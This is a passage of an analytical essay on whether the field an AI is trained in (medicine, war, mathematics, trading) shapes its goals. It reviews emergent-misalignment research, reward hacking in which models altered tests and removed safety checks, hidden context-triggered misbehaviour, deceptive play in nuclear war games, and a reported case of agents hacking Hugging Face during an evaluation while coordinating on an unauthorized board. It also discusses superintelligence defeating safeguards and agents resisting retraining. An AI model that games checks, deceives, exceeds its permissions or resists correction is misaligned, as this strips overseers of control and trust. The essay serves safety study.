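Heylighen also accepts that developers need guardrails to stop models from explaining how to build a bomb. If knowledge always came with good values, a model that knew the chemistry would already be unwilling to share it with a terrorist. The frame problem implies that an agent needs some values to focus on what is relevant, but those values don't have to be good. A burglar, for example, can judge what matters in a house by what he wants to steal.

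Giving the right answer also doesn't show that a model is motivated to act on it. Dung describes the same gap between moral knowledge and motivation. *AI Revealed Preferences* mentions earlier work in which models stated almost identical values, agreeing far more than people do, but often behaved quite differently from those values. Heylighen says that models have only "acquired preferences" and take their goals from users. If so, his argument shows that human values shape models' answers, but not what a more independent agent built from the same model would pursue.

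### Separating intelligence from its companions

The convergence in values that Mazeika and colleagues found among more capable models has at least four possible explanations. Intelligence might favour certain values. More capable models might have absorbed more of the same text, the explanation the researchers favour. Their developers might have used similar post-training. The values of weaker models might also be just as similar but harder to measure.

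The last possibility follows from a standard statistical formula. If two models' true utilities have a correlation of $r$, noisy measurements will have a correlation of about

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r\,\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of the variation in each model's measured utilities that reflect real preferences. Suppose that every pair of models has a true correlation of 0.9. If only 30 per cent of the variation is real for two weak models, their measured correlation will be 0.27. For two strong models at 95 per cent, it will be about 0.86. The chart would show dramatic convergence even though nobody's values had changed. Since weaker models do answer less consistently, some of the reported convergence is probably of this kind.

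There is direct evidence that data and later training can change a model's values without changing its intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. *Value Drifts* (2025) follows models through post-training and describes one that moved from neutrality on immigration to support for it. Researchers have also made models broadly harmful by training them on a narrow set of bad examples, an effect called emergent misalignment.

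*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) shows that the kind of post-training also affects a model's values. Models that had learned compassion for animals at an intermediate stage of training lost some of it after helpfulness training but kept it after coding training. The paper also cites work by Tice and colleagues in which adding text about well-behaved AI to pre-training reduced a misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent, though post-training weakened the effect.

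None of this rules out a further pull from intelligence. To look for one, researchers could write two large bodies of text that contain the same facts but different values. In one, for example, stories, advice and histories might treat loyalty to family as more important than honesty, and the other might reverse this. They would train models of several sizes on each, then give some of them no post-training and the rest one of two contrasting kinds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) already compares five routes through post-training and repeats each with different random seeds, which would be a good model for that half of the work. The possible causes predict different results:

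| Cause of convergence | Expected result as models grow |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | Models become more alike even across the two bodies of text |
| Shared text | Models become more alike only if they learned from the same text |
| Similar post-training | Models become more alike only if they had the same post-training |
| Less noise | Models do not become more alike once researchers correct for noise |

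Several causes could operate together, and the experiment could estimate the effect of each. It would be hard to change the values in a text without also changing what a reader could learn from it. Affordable models would also be far from superintelligent, so the experiment would miss any tendency toward particular values that appears only at much higher levels of ability.

The experiment would need to measure more than answers to questions, such as whether a model works harder when the result affects something it claims to prefer. *do llms have desires* describes the difficulty of finding suitable tasks. Telling models to give their absolute best effort did not raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, apparently because they already try as hard as they can. It did improve their persuasive essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese,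 so an incentive could also improve performance on those tasks.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its accurately fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between what models choose when asked and what motivates them to act. If that gap is general, models could come to agree almost perfectly about which outcomes are best while having little or no drive to bring them about. Developers who turn such models into agents would then supply much of that drive through the tasks they train the models on.

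## Whether the field an AI is trained in shapes its goals

If much of an AI's drive comes from the tasks developers train it on, the field of those tasks might affect its goals. Batin, Turchin and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* that a superintelligence based on medical AI could be safer than one based on military AI. One of them gave further reasons in an online forum comment, after the journal's editors had asked for cuts to the paper.

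### A tool for every problem

The commenter proposes that an agent tends to solve every problem with the tools it already has. A businessman pays for whatever he wants, and a hitman uses violence. If someone asked a fairly stupid military AI to solve cancer, it might launch nuclear strikes on every continent, whereas a medical AI would develop a cure. The commenter concedes that nobody knows whether this would hold for a superintelligence.

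Both machines in the example have the same goal and differ only in how they pursue it. The strikes would technically achieve that goal by killing everyone who could have cancer. The fault is in the goal, which omits keeping the patients alive, though the machine's tools affect which bad solution it finds first. The conjecture is therefore about instrumental goals. It would describe an exception to the orthogonality thesis only if it included a further step, such as an agent using force so often that it came to value force for its own sake.

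More intelligence should weaken the habit of choosing a poor tool because it is familiar, since that is a failure of means-ends reasoning. A superintelligent military AI that wanted patients to live would obtain a laboratory. One that wanted only to eliminate cases of cancer might use a weapon, but so might a superintelligent medical AI with the same goal, since it would know a great deal about lethal diseases. Beren's argument about efficiency suggests that the habit could last longer in systems that rely on learned responses instead of planning each step from scratch.

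### Minds joined to human minds

The commenter's other reason is that medical AI would be closely connected with human minds from the start. It might grow out of brain–computer interfaces or uploads, which are working digital copies of human brains. Such an AI would think more like a person, so it would make fewer common-sense mistakes, and it might also have values closer to human ones.

Bostrom describes a similar way to predict what a superintelligence will want, which he calls "predictability through inheritance". A digital mind that copies a person's brain in fine detail might inherit that person's motives, and might keep some of them after upgrades make it superintelligent. He advises caution because copying the brain, or later running or enhancing the copy, could corrupt the person's values.

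This caveat is a particular problem for the medical argument, which relies on people enhancing themselves repeatedly until they become part of a superintelligence. Each enhancement could change their values. Even a perfect copy would inherit the motives of the person copied, who might be cruel.

Other fields could use the method too. An army could upload a soldier or connect a pilot's brain to a weapons system. If copying human minds makes AI safer, medicine has an advantage only to the extent that its developers are more likely to do it. In any case, copying would not affect weak orthogonality, because the copy would get its values from the person, not from its own intelligence.

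Nobody can yet test this idea on a superintelligent upload. Researchers can more easily test whether habits spread from one field to other tasks, by training a language model on a single field and then asking it about something else.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, and a version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing security holes that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, which is known as emergent misalignment.

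Betley's team also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same kind of request with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned. The second comparison is especially informative because it changed whether writing the code amounted to harming an unsuspecting user, but not the code itself.

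Not every model reacts this way to insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley's team saw the strongest effects in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for programming. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that, within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, the effect appeared only in versions specialized for code. Perhaps the effect requires enough programming ability to tell that the code is bad.

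### Bad advice in eight fields

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect was peculiar to programming by using bad examples from health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then asked each copy 44 questions designed to reveal harmful intentions or illegal advice.

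Training a model on wrong answers in any of the eight fields made it misaligned to a similar degree, while training on correct answers in the same fields did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. The misalignment also appeared outside the field of training. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

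Insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice, probably in part because models trained on code sometimes answered unrelated questions with more code, which the researchers did not count as misaligned. This is a small, literal example of the habit the forum comment describes, since the models had learned to use one tool and used it where nobody wanted it. But here the habit was harmless in itself and made the models look less misaligned.

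Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using an automatic grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about code, health, law or cars. In many of these cases, misalignment again spread to other fields, even though the model had no examples of bad answers to copy.

### Does any field corrupt models more?

Edward Turner and colleagues made three more sets of bad advice in 2025, on medicine, investing and extreme sports. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used these sets to train three copies of a small Qwen model. They asked each copy 168 questions from outside its field, eight times each, and counted the answers that were coherent but misaligned.

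They also looked for the parts of the model responsible for the misalignment, focusing on attention heads, which carry information between different positions in a text. For each copy, they picked the five heads that seemed to contribute most and replaced their output with the original model's. They tested this on a smaller set of nine questions.

| Share of misaligned answers | Medicine | Investing | Extreme sports |
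|---|---|---|---|
| 168 questions | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Nine questions | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Nine questions, five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted these heads' output from one copy to another. On average, this recovered between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. Bad medical advice and bad investment advice therefore seem to change the model in partly the same way. All three copies came from one small model, so this may not be true of other models.

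Investment advice came first in both tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two models on each of the three sets, but mixed in an equal amount of ordinary conversation. Of the six models, only a Qwen model trained on investment advice was clearly misaligned, at 18 per cent.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that finance is an especially corrupting field. The standard test includes the question "How do I make a quick buck?", and a model trained on risky investments may answer it badly by repeating what it learned. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* leaves out answers within the training field for this reason. Haseeb and Tahir used questions from outside each field, so such repetition can't fully explain their result, but the investment examples might be worse than the medical ones.

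Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, show how much individual examples can matter. They trained a model on about 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which made roughly 45 per cent of its answers misaligned. They then estimated how much each example had contributed to the misalignment and trained new copies on selected examples. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55. Training on just 5 per cent of the advice could produce a rate of up to 60 per cent or only 20, depending on which examples were selected.

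Two batches from the same field can therefore differ by 40 percentage points, whereas the three fields in Haseeb and Tahir's larger test differed by fewer than eight. This comparison is rough because the models and questions were different. The influential examples also varied from model to model, which makes it even harder to attribute a rate to the field itself.

### A wider comparison

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons, covering eight models and 13 sets of bad examples. Ten came from particular subjects, including medicine, law, finance, mathematics, politics and code. The other three taught malice, made-up facts or flattery across many subjects. The researchers then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and help with weapons, using up to 3,202 questions, none from the field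 the model was trained in.

They measured how far each behaviour had moved towards the worst possible rate:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a model deceived users in 20 per cent of answers before training and 40 per cent afterwards, $\Delta$ is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A negative value means the model improved.

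The average was 0.233 after training on bad examples and −0.023 after training on the harmless comparison sets, nearly all of which paired the same questions with good answers. Results varied widely between models, from 0.565 for one of Mistral's models to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The training method may have reached fewer parts of the Qwen model, so its low result doesn't necessarily mean it is more resistant.

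The flattery and made-up-fact sets had average shifts of 0.33 and 0.31, each more than twice the average for bad financial advice. This fits the idea that conduct matters more than subject, though the comparison slightly overstates the difference. The researchers had to leave some behaviours out of the averages for those two sets because too few questions remained. One was help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the behaviour that changed least overall.

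Any ranking of fields would also depend on the test. Training on incorrect mathematics produced a score of zero on Betley's eight original questions but raised deception by 0.31 on the new measure. A developer who used only the older test might conclude that this training was harmless. Across all 13 training sets, the two tests ranked 21 per cent of pairs in opposite orders.

### Subject matter or bad conduct

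Experiments mostly show bad conduct spreading to other tasks, whereas the tool-habit conjecture predicts that the subject of training will spread. Models trained on the same kind of bad answers in different subjects become similarly misaligned. For example, bad medical advice makes models about as harmful as bad advice on extreme sports does. Training on good answers in the same subjects usually causes no misalignment.

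Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of character. If it is then trained to give bad advice about cars, acting like a malicious or sarcastic character makes that advice easier to predict. Training therefore strengthens that character, and the model takes on the character's other habits too.

They support this by examining the model's internal activity. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models that had earned rewards for bad answers described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona. The misaligned behavior still varied with the training data. For example, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned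 wanting control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

The harmless comparison sets are less useful for judging whether good training in one field is better than good training in another. GPT-4o rarely gave misaligned answers before this training, so training it on correct medical answers could barely improve it. The medical and mathematical models both have misalignment scores close to zero, so the test can't show which is better aligned.

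A model that is already misaligned has more room for improvement. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then nearly eliminated its misaligned answers by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Good health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned after the same number of training steps, so good conduct can also spread between fields. Domingues and colleagues found a hint of the same effect, with deception falling by 0.114 on average after training on the harmless datasets.

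In one result that fits less well, the Mistral model shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other harmless dataset shifted any model by more than 0.090. The secure-code set was the only harmless one that did not reuse the questions from its harmful counterpart. The researchers treat the result as a possible sign that training on code in general contributed to this model's shift.

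### When the subject brings the conduct back

The subject a model is trained on can still affect when it behaves badly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed the road trip in "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3 per cent were misaligned.

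The model gave other kinds of misaligned answers besides recommending poison when a conversation was related to the subject in which it had learned to do harm. This is closer to the idea in the forum comment, although fish are not a tool and the model did not generally bring them up.

The effect was much larger with code. Training GPT-4o on a mixture of Betley's insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations kept its misalignment below 0.4 per cent on the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. But when told to format its answers as Python code, the model trained with only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time.

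Developers building AI for a particular field would normally mix specialist material with ordinary conversations, so a few bad examples could leave a medical AI polite in general tests but harmful on the ward. Later training on good examples may hide the problem without removing it. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but about 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it had to use the code format.

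Dubiński and colleagues also tested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1, a newer model, still seemed harmless after this training when they asked it the standard questions. But when they presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code remained close to zero. A legitimate reason for the request therefore seems to limit the misalignment to similar contexts more than it prevents the model from learning it. The effect in GPT-4o was tiny, at 0.3 per cent.

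### Cheating on programming tasks

In these experiments, researchers deliberately taught the model to behave badly. Models can also learn to behave badly by accident, as when the CoastRunners agent found a way to score points without finishing the race. In programming, developers often reward a model when its code passes automatic tests, and the model may learn to alter or skip the tests instead of solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking.

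Wang and colleagues studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat in about 80 per cent of programming tasks because its grader did not detect the cheating. A second copy trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader hardly ever cheated. Both scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but the cheating model more often pretended to have used tools it didn't have and was more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. GPT-4o changed in similar ways after training on 6,000 examples of cheating.

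Because the field and the tasks were the same under both graders, the comparison shows that successful cheating, rather than practice at programming, made the models deceptive. A model that had earned rewards by getting around one check became more likely to get around others, but it did not become openly malicious, as models trained on bad advice can.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that reward hacking had led to broader misalignment. In their study, which Dubiński and colleagues discuss, models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks like those the company uses for its products. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed substantially reduced the misalignment. This resembles Betley's experiment with code for teaching, since in both cases the model behaved much the same during training but had a more innocent reason for it.

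After Anthropic's team gave a misaligned model further training in conversation, its misalignment depended on the context. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that permission to cheat may have a similar weakness. In their smaller experiments, models trained with such explanations could still become misaligned when a later instruction resembled the one used in training.

### Language models in nuclear crises

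Half of the original conjecture is about military AI, but these experiments do not train models for war. Other researchers have instructed general-purpose models to play a military role. Unlike training, a role does not change the model itself and lasts only as long as the instructions do, so the same model could play a general in one conversation and a nurse in the next.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so the model could bluff. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

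The models often deceived each other, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing badly, though some reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

The results show how general-purpose models may act when someone puts them in charge of a nuclear power and asks them to win a contest. They don't show that military work makes AI violent, because Payne used the same models that millions of people use for other things, and these hadn't become warlike through practice at war. A lack of peaceful tools can't explain the results either, since diplomacy and surrender were always available.

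Small changes to the situation also had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. Each figure comes from only a handful of games, but the reversal is striking because each model had the same training in both conditions.

Training may still explain some of the differences between models. Payne sees parallels with an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player chooses whether to cooperate with or exploit the other. In that study, Google's Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models tended to cooperate even with hostile opponents, and Claude was more flexible. The general training a developer gives its models might therefore affect how they play a war game, which is almost the reverse of military training affecting how a model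 does other tasks.

The way researchers present a crisis also affects how models respond. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two invented countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons, compete for a resource. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine models took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. If wording can change whether a model takes part at all, the choices it makes in a game are weak evidence of its goals.

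### What would test the conjecture

A fair test would separate the effect of the field from the effect of the conduct taught in training. Researchers could train four copies of the same model, two on medicine and two on military planning. In each field, one copy would learn from careful, lawful work and the other from needlessly harmful work. The researchers would then give all four copies problems from neither field, such as a traffic jam or a quarrel between neighbours, along with the original request to end cancer.

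If the tool-habit conjecture is right, the lawful military model should suggest force more often than the lawful medical one. If only conduct spreads, the two lawful models should behave alike and the two harmful models should behave worse. The experiments on bad advice make the second result more likely, but they don't rule out a smaller effect of subject. The test should also include some questions with military or medical details, because Dubiński's fish recipes show that misalignment can stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data.

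Even if subject matter had no direct effect, AIs trained in different fields could still end up with different goals, because some fields may teach bad conduct more often than others. Planning a battle can involve deceiving an enemy, for example, whereas a doctor should normally be honest with a patient. A model trained to plan battles might learn to deceive only enemies, or it might become more deceptive in general. In programming, automatic tests make it easy to reward a model for cheating. A hospital's AI could also learn to cheat if it were rewarded for good records instead of healthy patients.

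These differences would affect the likelihood claim but would not count against weak orthogonality. If anything, the experiments illustrate it. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on bad examples lost an average of 1.36 percentage points on tests of ability, while those trained on good examples gained 0.14. The models trained on bad examples changed greatly in behaviour but lost little ability, and both kinds of model started from the same original.

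It is also unclear whether these models acquired new final goals. Most of the tests record what a model says in reply to a question, and retraining on a few pages of secure code can remove much of the misalignment. One would expect an agent determined to keep its goals to resist this retraining, though the models had little opportunity to do so. An AI that could resist, and had learned its behavior over years of work in one field, might be much harder to correct.

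## How to compare the safety of AI in different fields

Two AIs that are equally likely to have a harmful goal may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, since one might control missiles while the other can only write advice for a doctor to read. A harmful goal is only the first of several things that have to go wrong before an AI does serious harm, and fields also differ in how likely the others are.

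### Four factors

A simple model estimates the expected harm from one AI system over a fixed period, such as a year, by multiplying four numbers:

$$H = P(G) \times P(M \mid G) \times P(F \mid G, M) \times L$$

$G$ means that the AI has a goal that would lead it to do serious harm, $M$ that it has the means to do it, and $F$ that the safeguards fail. The bar means "given that", and $L$ is the average loss when all three are true. As an invented example, suppose a medical AI has a 2 per cent chance of having a harmful goal. If it has one, there is a 20 per cent chance that it has the means to act on it. If it has both, there is a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards fail. If the loss would be 100 units, the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 0.2 units.

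The conditions matter because an AI with a harmful goal may look for the means to achieve it and try to get around safeguards. A barrier that stops 99 per cent of accidents might stop far fewer deliberate attempts. The model leaves out honest mistakes and misuse by people, although the last three factors would also apply to a person with a harmful aim.

Now suppose that a military AI is much more likely to have the means, at 80 per cent, but that its safeguards fail only 10 per cent of the time. For simplicity, the loss is again 100 units. If $g$ is the chance of a harmful goal and $r$ is the product of the other three factors, $r$ is 10 for medicine and 8 for war. War is the more dangerous field whenever

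$$\frac{g_{\text{war}}}{g_{\text{medicine}}} > \frac{r_{\text{medicine}}}{r_{\text{war}}}$$

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 1.25, so military AI would be more dangerous than medical AI only if it were over 25 per cent more likely to have a harmful goal.

Weak orthogonality implies only that harmful goals are possible in both fields, not that $g$ is equal in them. Two dice can each land on six even if one of them is loaded. To conclude that the chances are equal, we would need a claim about likelihood, such as Gallow's assumption that goals nobody designed are a random draw from all possible goals.

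An exception to the orthogonality thesis can change the ranking of fields by expected harm only if it changes the chance of a harmful goal by a different proportion in different fields. If it halved the chance in every field, the ranking would stay the same. Taking the same number of percentage points off each chance can be enough to change it. Suppose a harmful goal would do 10 units of harm in medicine and 8 in war. If the chance is 2 per cent in medicine and 2.4 per cent in war, the expected harms are 0.2 and 0.192, so medicine is slightly more dangerous. If an exception takes one percentage point off each chance, the expected harms become 0.1 and 0.112, so war is more dangerous.

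### Weapons, laboratories and theorems

Access to dangerous means may vary more within a field than between fields. A military AI that commands weapons already has the means to kill many people, but many others can only schedule repairs or translate documents. A medical AI might run a robotic laboratory that could make poisons as well as drugs. A trading AI has a network connection and money that it could use to buy other means. A comparison of medicine with war should therefore specify which systems it covers.

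Work on cryptography in 2026 suggests that even a system that only proves theorems could do harm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Another worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

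In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led researchers at each company, working separately, to flaws in some internet cryptography. These flaws were there from the start, because they lie in the mathematics on which the cryptography is based. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

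Anyone who reads a dangerous finding of this kind may be able to use it, even if the model that produced it has no network connection. In mathematics, the chance of having the means therefore depends partly on who sees the results. Replacing the vulnerable cryptography would reduce the loss if the findings leaked or someone else made them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer standards, which rely on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027.

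### Checking results and undoing mistakes

Mathematics has the advantage that its results are often easy to check. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, and anyone can run an attack on encryption to see whether it recovers the secret keys. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Checking that a result is correct also doesn't show whether it is safe to use, since an attack on encryption is more dangerous if it works.

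Other fields offer slower or less reliable checks. A harmful drug recommendation can look sensible until a trial exposes it, and a trial may take years. A trading strategy shows a profit or loss almost at once, but a run of profits may come from luck or from a risk that hasn't yet caused a loss. Military planners have few real wars to learn from, and the enemy is trying to mislead them. An AI with a harmful goal could hide it more easily in fields where good and bad work look alike for a long time.

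Fields also differ in whether anyone can undo the damage. An exchange can sometimes cancel trades, and a mathematician can withdraw a faulty proof. But nobody can bring back a dead patient, reverse a missile strike, or make the world forget a published method of attack. A doctor who notices a problem early can at least stop the treatment before it harms the next patient, but this protection is weaker if thousands of hospitals follow the same AI's advice at once.

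These differences affect the third and fourth factors even if goals are equally likely to be harmful in every field. They don't give an obvious ranking of fields by safety, because work in mathematics is easy to check but can produce findings that nobody can take back, while work in medicine is hard to check but usually lets people intervene between one patient and the next.

### The case for military control

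The editors who asked for cuts to the paper on medical AI reportedly suggested that military AI would be safer, because armies invest more in controlling their systems than start-ups run by biohackers do. They were considering an AI that rapidly improves itself to superintelligence. The forum commenter who reported this agreed that the claim seemed true if such rapid self-improvement happens and the orthogonality thesis holds.

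The orthogonality thesis alone can't support that conclusion. If we add the claim that harmful goals are equally likely in both fields, better safeguards would be a good reason to prefer military AI. In the invented example, these safeguards make military AI slightly safer than medical AI, even though military AI is four times as likely to have the means to cause harm.

The argument also compares armies with groups of biohackers, which probably have much weaker controls than a hospital or an established maker of medical devices. An army rushing out a new weapon may have weaker controls than usual. Armies are experienced at keeping secrets, guarding buildings and deciding who may give orders. That should help prevent theft and unauthorized use, but it doesn't reveal whether an AI that seems obedient has a harmful goal. Secrecy may even make such a goal harder to discover by keeping outside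 researchers away. An army that fears its enemy is ahead also has a reason to remove human checks that slow its systems down.

Money and expertise don't guarantee control either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorized message board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

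One incident is weak evidence of how often safeguards fail, and no direct evidence about armies. But it happened at a wealthy developer during a test of a dangerous ability, when people had good reason to be watching. Such tests are risky because researchers can only measure how well an AI attacks computers by letting it try. Military developers would face the same problem with more dangerous abilities.

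### The exceptions in four fields

The proposed exceptions to orthogonality concern only the first factor. The table shows how each might affect the goals of AI in four fields if it were real.

| Exception | Medicine | War | Mathematics | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and cost | May trim complicated concern for patients | May drop rarely used rules that protect civilians | Little to trim | Little to trim |
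| Bargaining and competition | Patients and regulators favour trustworthy motives | A few strong rivals favour loyalty and revenge | Little pressure | Many rivals favour whatever keeps a firm in business |
| Moral knowledge | Better goals, perhaps sooner | Better goals | Better goals, perhaps later | Better goals |
| Changing concepts | "Health" and "consent" may shift | "Civilian" and "enemy" may shift | "Proof" is fairly stable | "Profit" is fairly stable |
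| Training | Teaches care, or how to make records look good | May teach deception and harm | Strict proof checking discourages cheating | May teach exploitation of loopholes |

Most of these entries are guesses about where each argument would lead. The entries on training have the most evidence, which comes from the experiments on emergent misalignment, but none of those experiments trained a model for war.

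The entries on bargaining loosely match the three environments that Miller and colleagues describe, in which an AI has no serious rivals, a few, or a great many. Bargaining also depends on whether other agents can see an AI's goals, which varies between fields. A medical regulator can demand to inspect a system, so a medical AI might benefit from actually becoming trustworthy. Trading firms hide their methods from one another, so a trading AI would gain less by changing its goals, and competition would work mainly by driving unprofitable systems out of business. An army may want its enemy to see that its AI desires revenge, but to see very little else about the AI's goals.

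Most people would like moral knowledge to be an exception to the orthogonality thesis, but it may not affect how fields rank in safety. If every sufficiently intelligent AI discovered what is right and acted on it, military AI would improve along with medical AI. Medicine would gain an advantage only if working with people helped an AI learn morality sooner, as Railton's account of learning through cooperation might suggest.

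When an AI's concepts change, a theorem prover's goal would probably be more stable than that of a medical AI that cares about patients, because the medical AI has more concepts to carry over. This would count against medicine. But a stable goal isn't necessarily safe, since an AI devoted only to proofs has no reason to care what happens to people while it searches for proofs.

The next table applies each exception separately to the earlier example of medicine and war. All the numbers are invented. Each expected harm is the chance of a harmful goal multiplied by 10 for medicine or 8 for war.

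| Exception | Harmful goal, medicine | Harmful goal, war | Expected harm, medicine | Expected harm, war | More dangerous field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 0.20 | 0.16 | Medicine |
| Memory and cost | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.25 | 0.20 | Medicine |
| Moral knowledge | 1% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.08 | Medicine |
| Changing concepts | 3% | 2.5% | 0.30 | 0.20 | Medicine |
| Bargaining and competition | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.15 | 0.20 | War |
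| Training | 2% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.32 | War |

Bargaining and training each reverse which field is safer, because each makes a harmful goal more than 1.25 times as likely in war as in medicine. Moral knowledge halves the harm in both fields, so it doesn't change which is safer. It matters for deciding whether to build either system, but not for choosing between the two fields.

Better safeguards could easily undo these flips. If the army reduced the failure rate of its safeguards from 10 to 4 per cent, $r$ for war would fall from 8 to 3.2 and the threshold would rise from 1.25 to about 3.1, so none of the exceptions in the table would make war the more dangerous field. A modest difference in goals can change which field is more dangerous only when the fields are nearly equal in other respects.

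### What changes with superintelligence

A superintelligence might not stay within its field. A medical AI with no weapons could get them by earning money, persuading people or breaking into networks, so the chance that an AI has the means to do harm might approach 100 per cent in every field. The loss might also be similar in every field, since an AI able to take over the world could do so whether it worked in a hospital or a barracks.

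If the safeguards' failure rates in the example stayed the same, $r$ would become 50 for medicine and 10 for war. Military AI would be five times as safe, unless it was also much more likely to have a harmful goal. The editors' argument is most convincing in this case.

A superintelligence might also defeat the safeguards in either field. Then $r$ would be 100 for both, and even a tiny difference in the chance of a harmful goal would decide the ranking. Exceptions to orthogonality that affect fields differently would therefore matter most for the most powerful systems. These are also the systems with the least evidence about whether training in a field, or the habit of using a familiar tool, has any lasting effect on their goals.

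### One model in many fields

The main objection to comparing fields is that many of them now use the same general models. The models that played nuclear leaders in Payne's crisis games also answer everyday questions for millions of people. If a hospital, an army and a bank all use the same model, there may be no separate "medical AI" with goals to compare with those of a "military AI".

This objection is strong against claims about goals, but it doesn't apply to the other three factors. If a model is equally likely to have a harmful goal in every field, the ranking of fields depends only on the means, safeguards and losses. Developers can also vary the means available to a single model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity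 abilities to trusted testers.

A shared model also doesn't always behave the same way, because specialist training can change a copy of it. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training on fish recipes and insecure code produced misbehaviour that appeared mainly when a prompt resembled the training data. A model could therefore be reliable on a hospital ward but unreliable in a bank, so testing it in one field wouldn't establish how it behaves in another.

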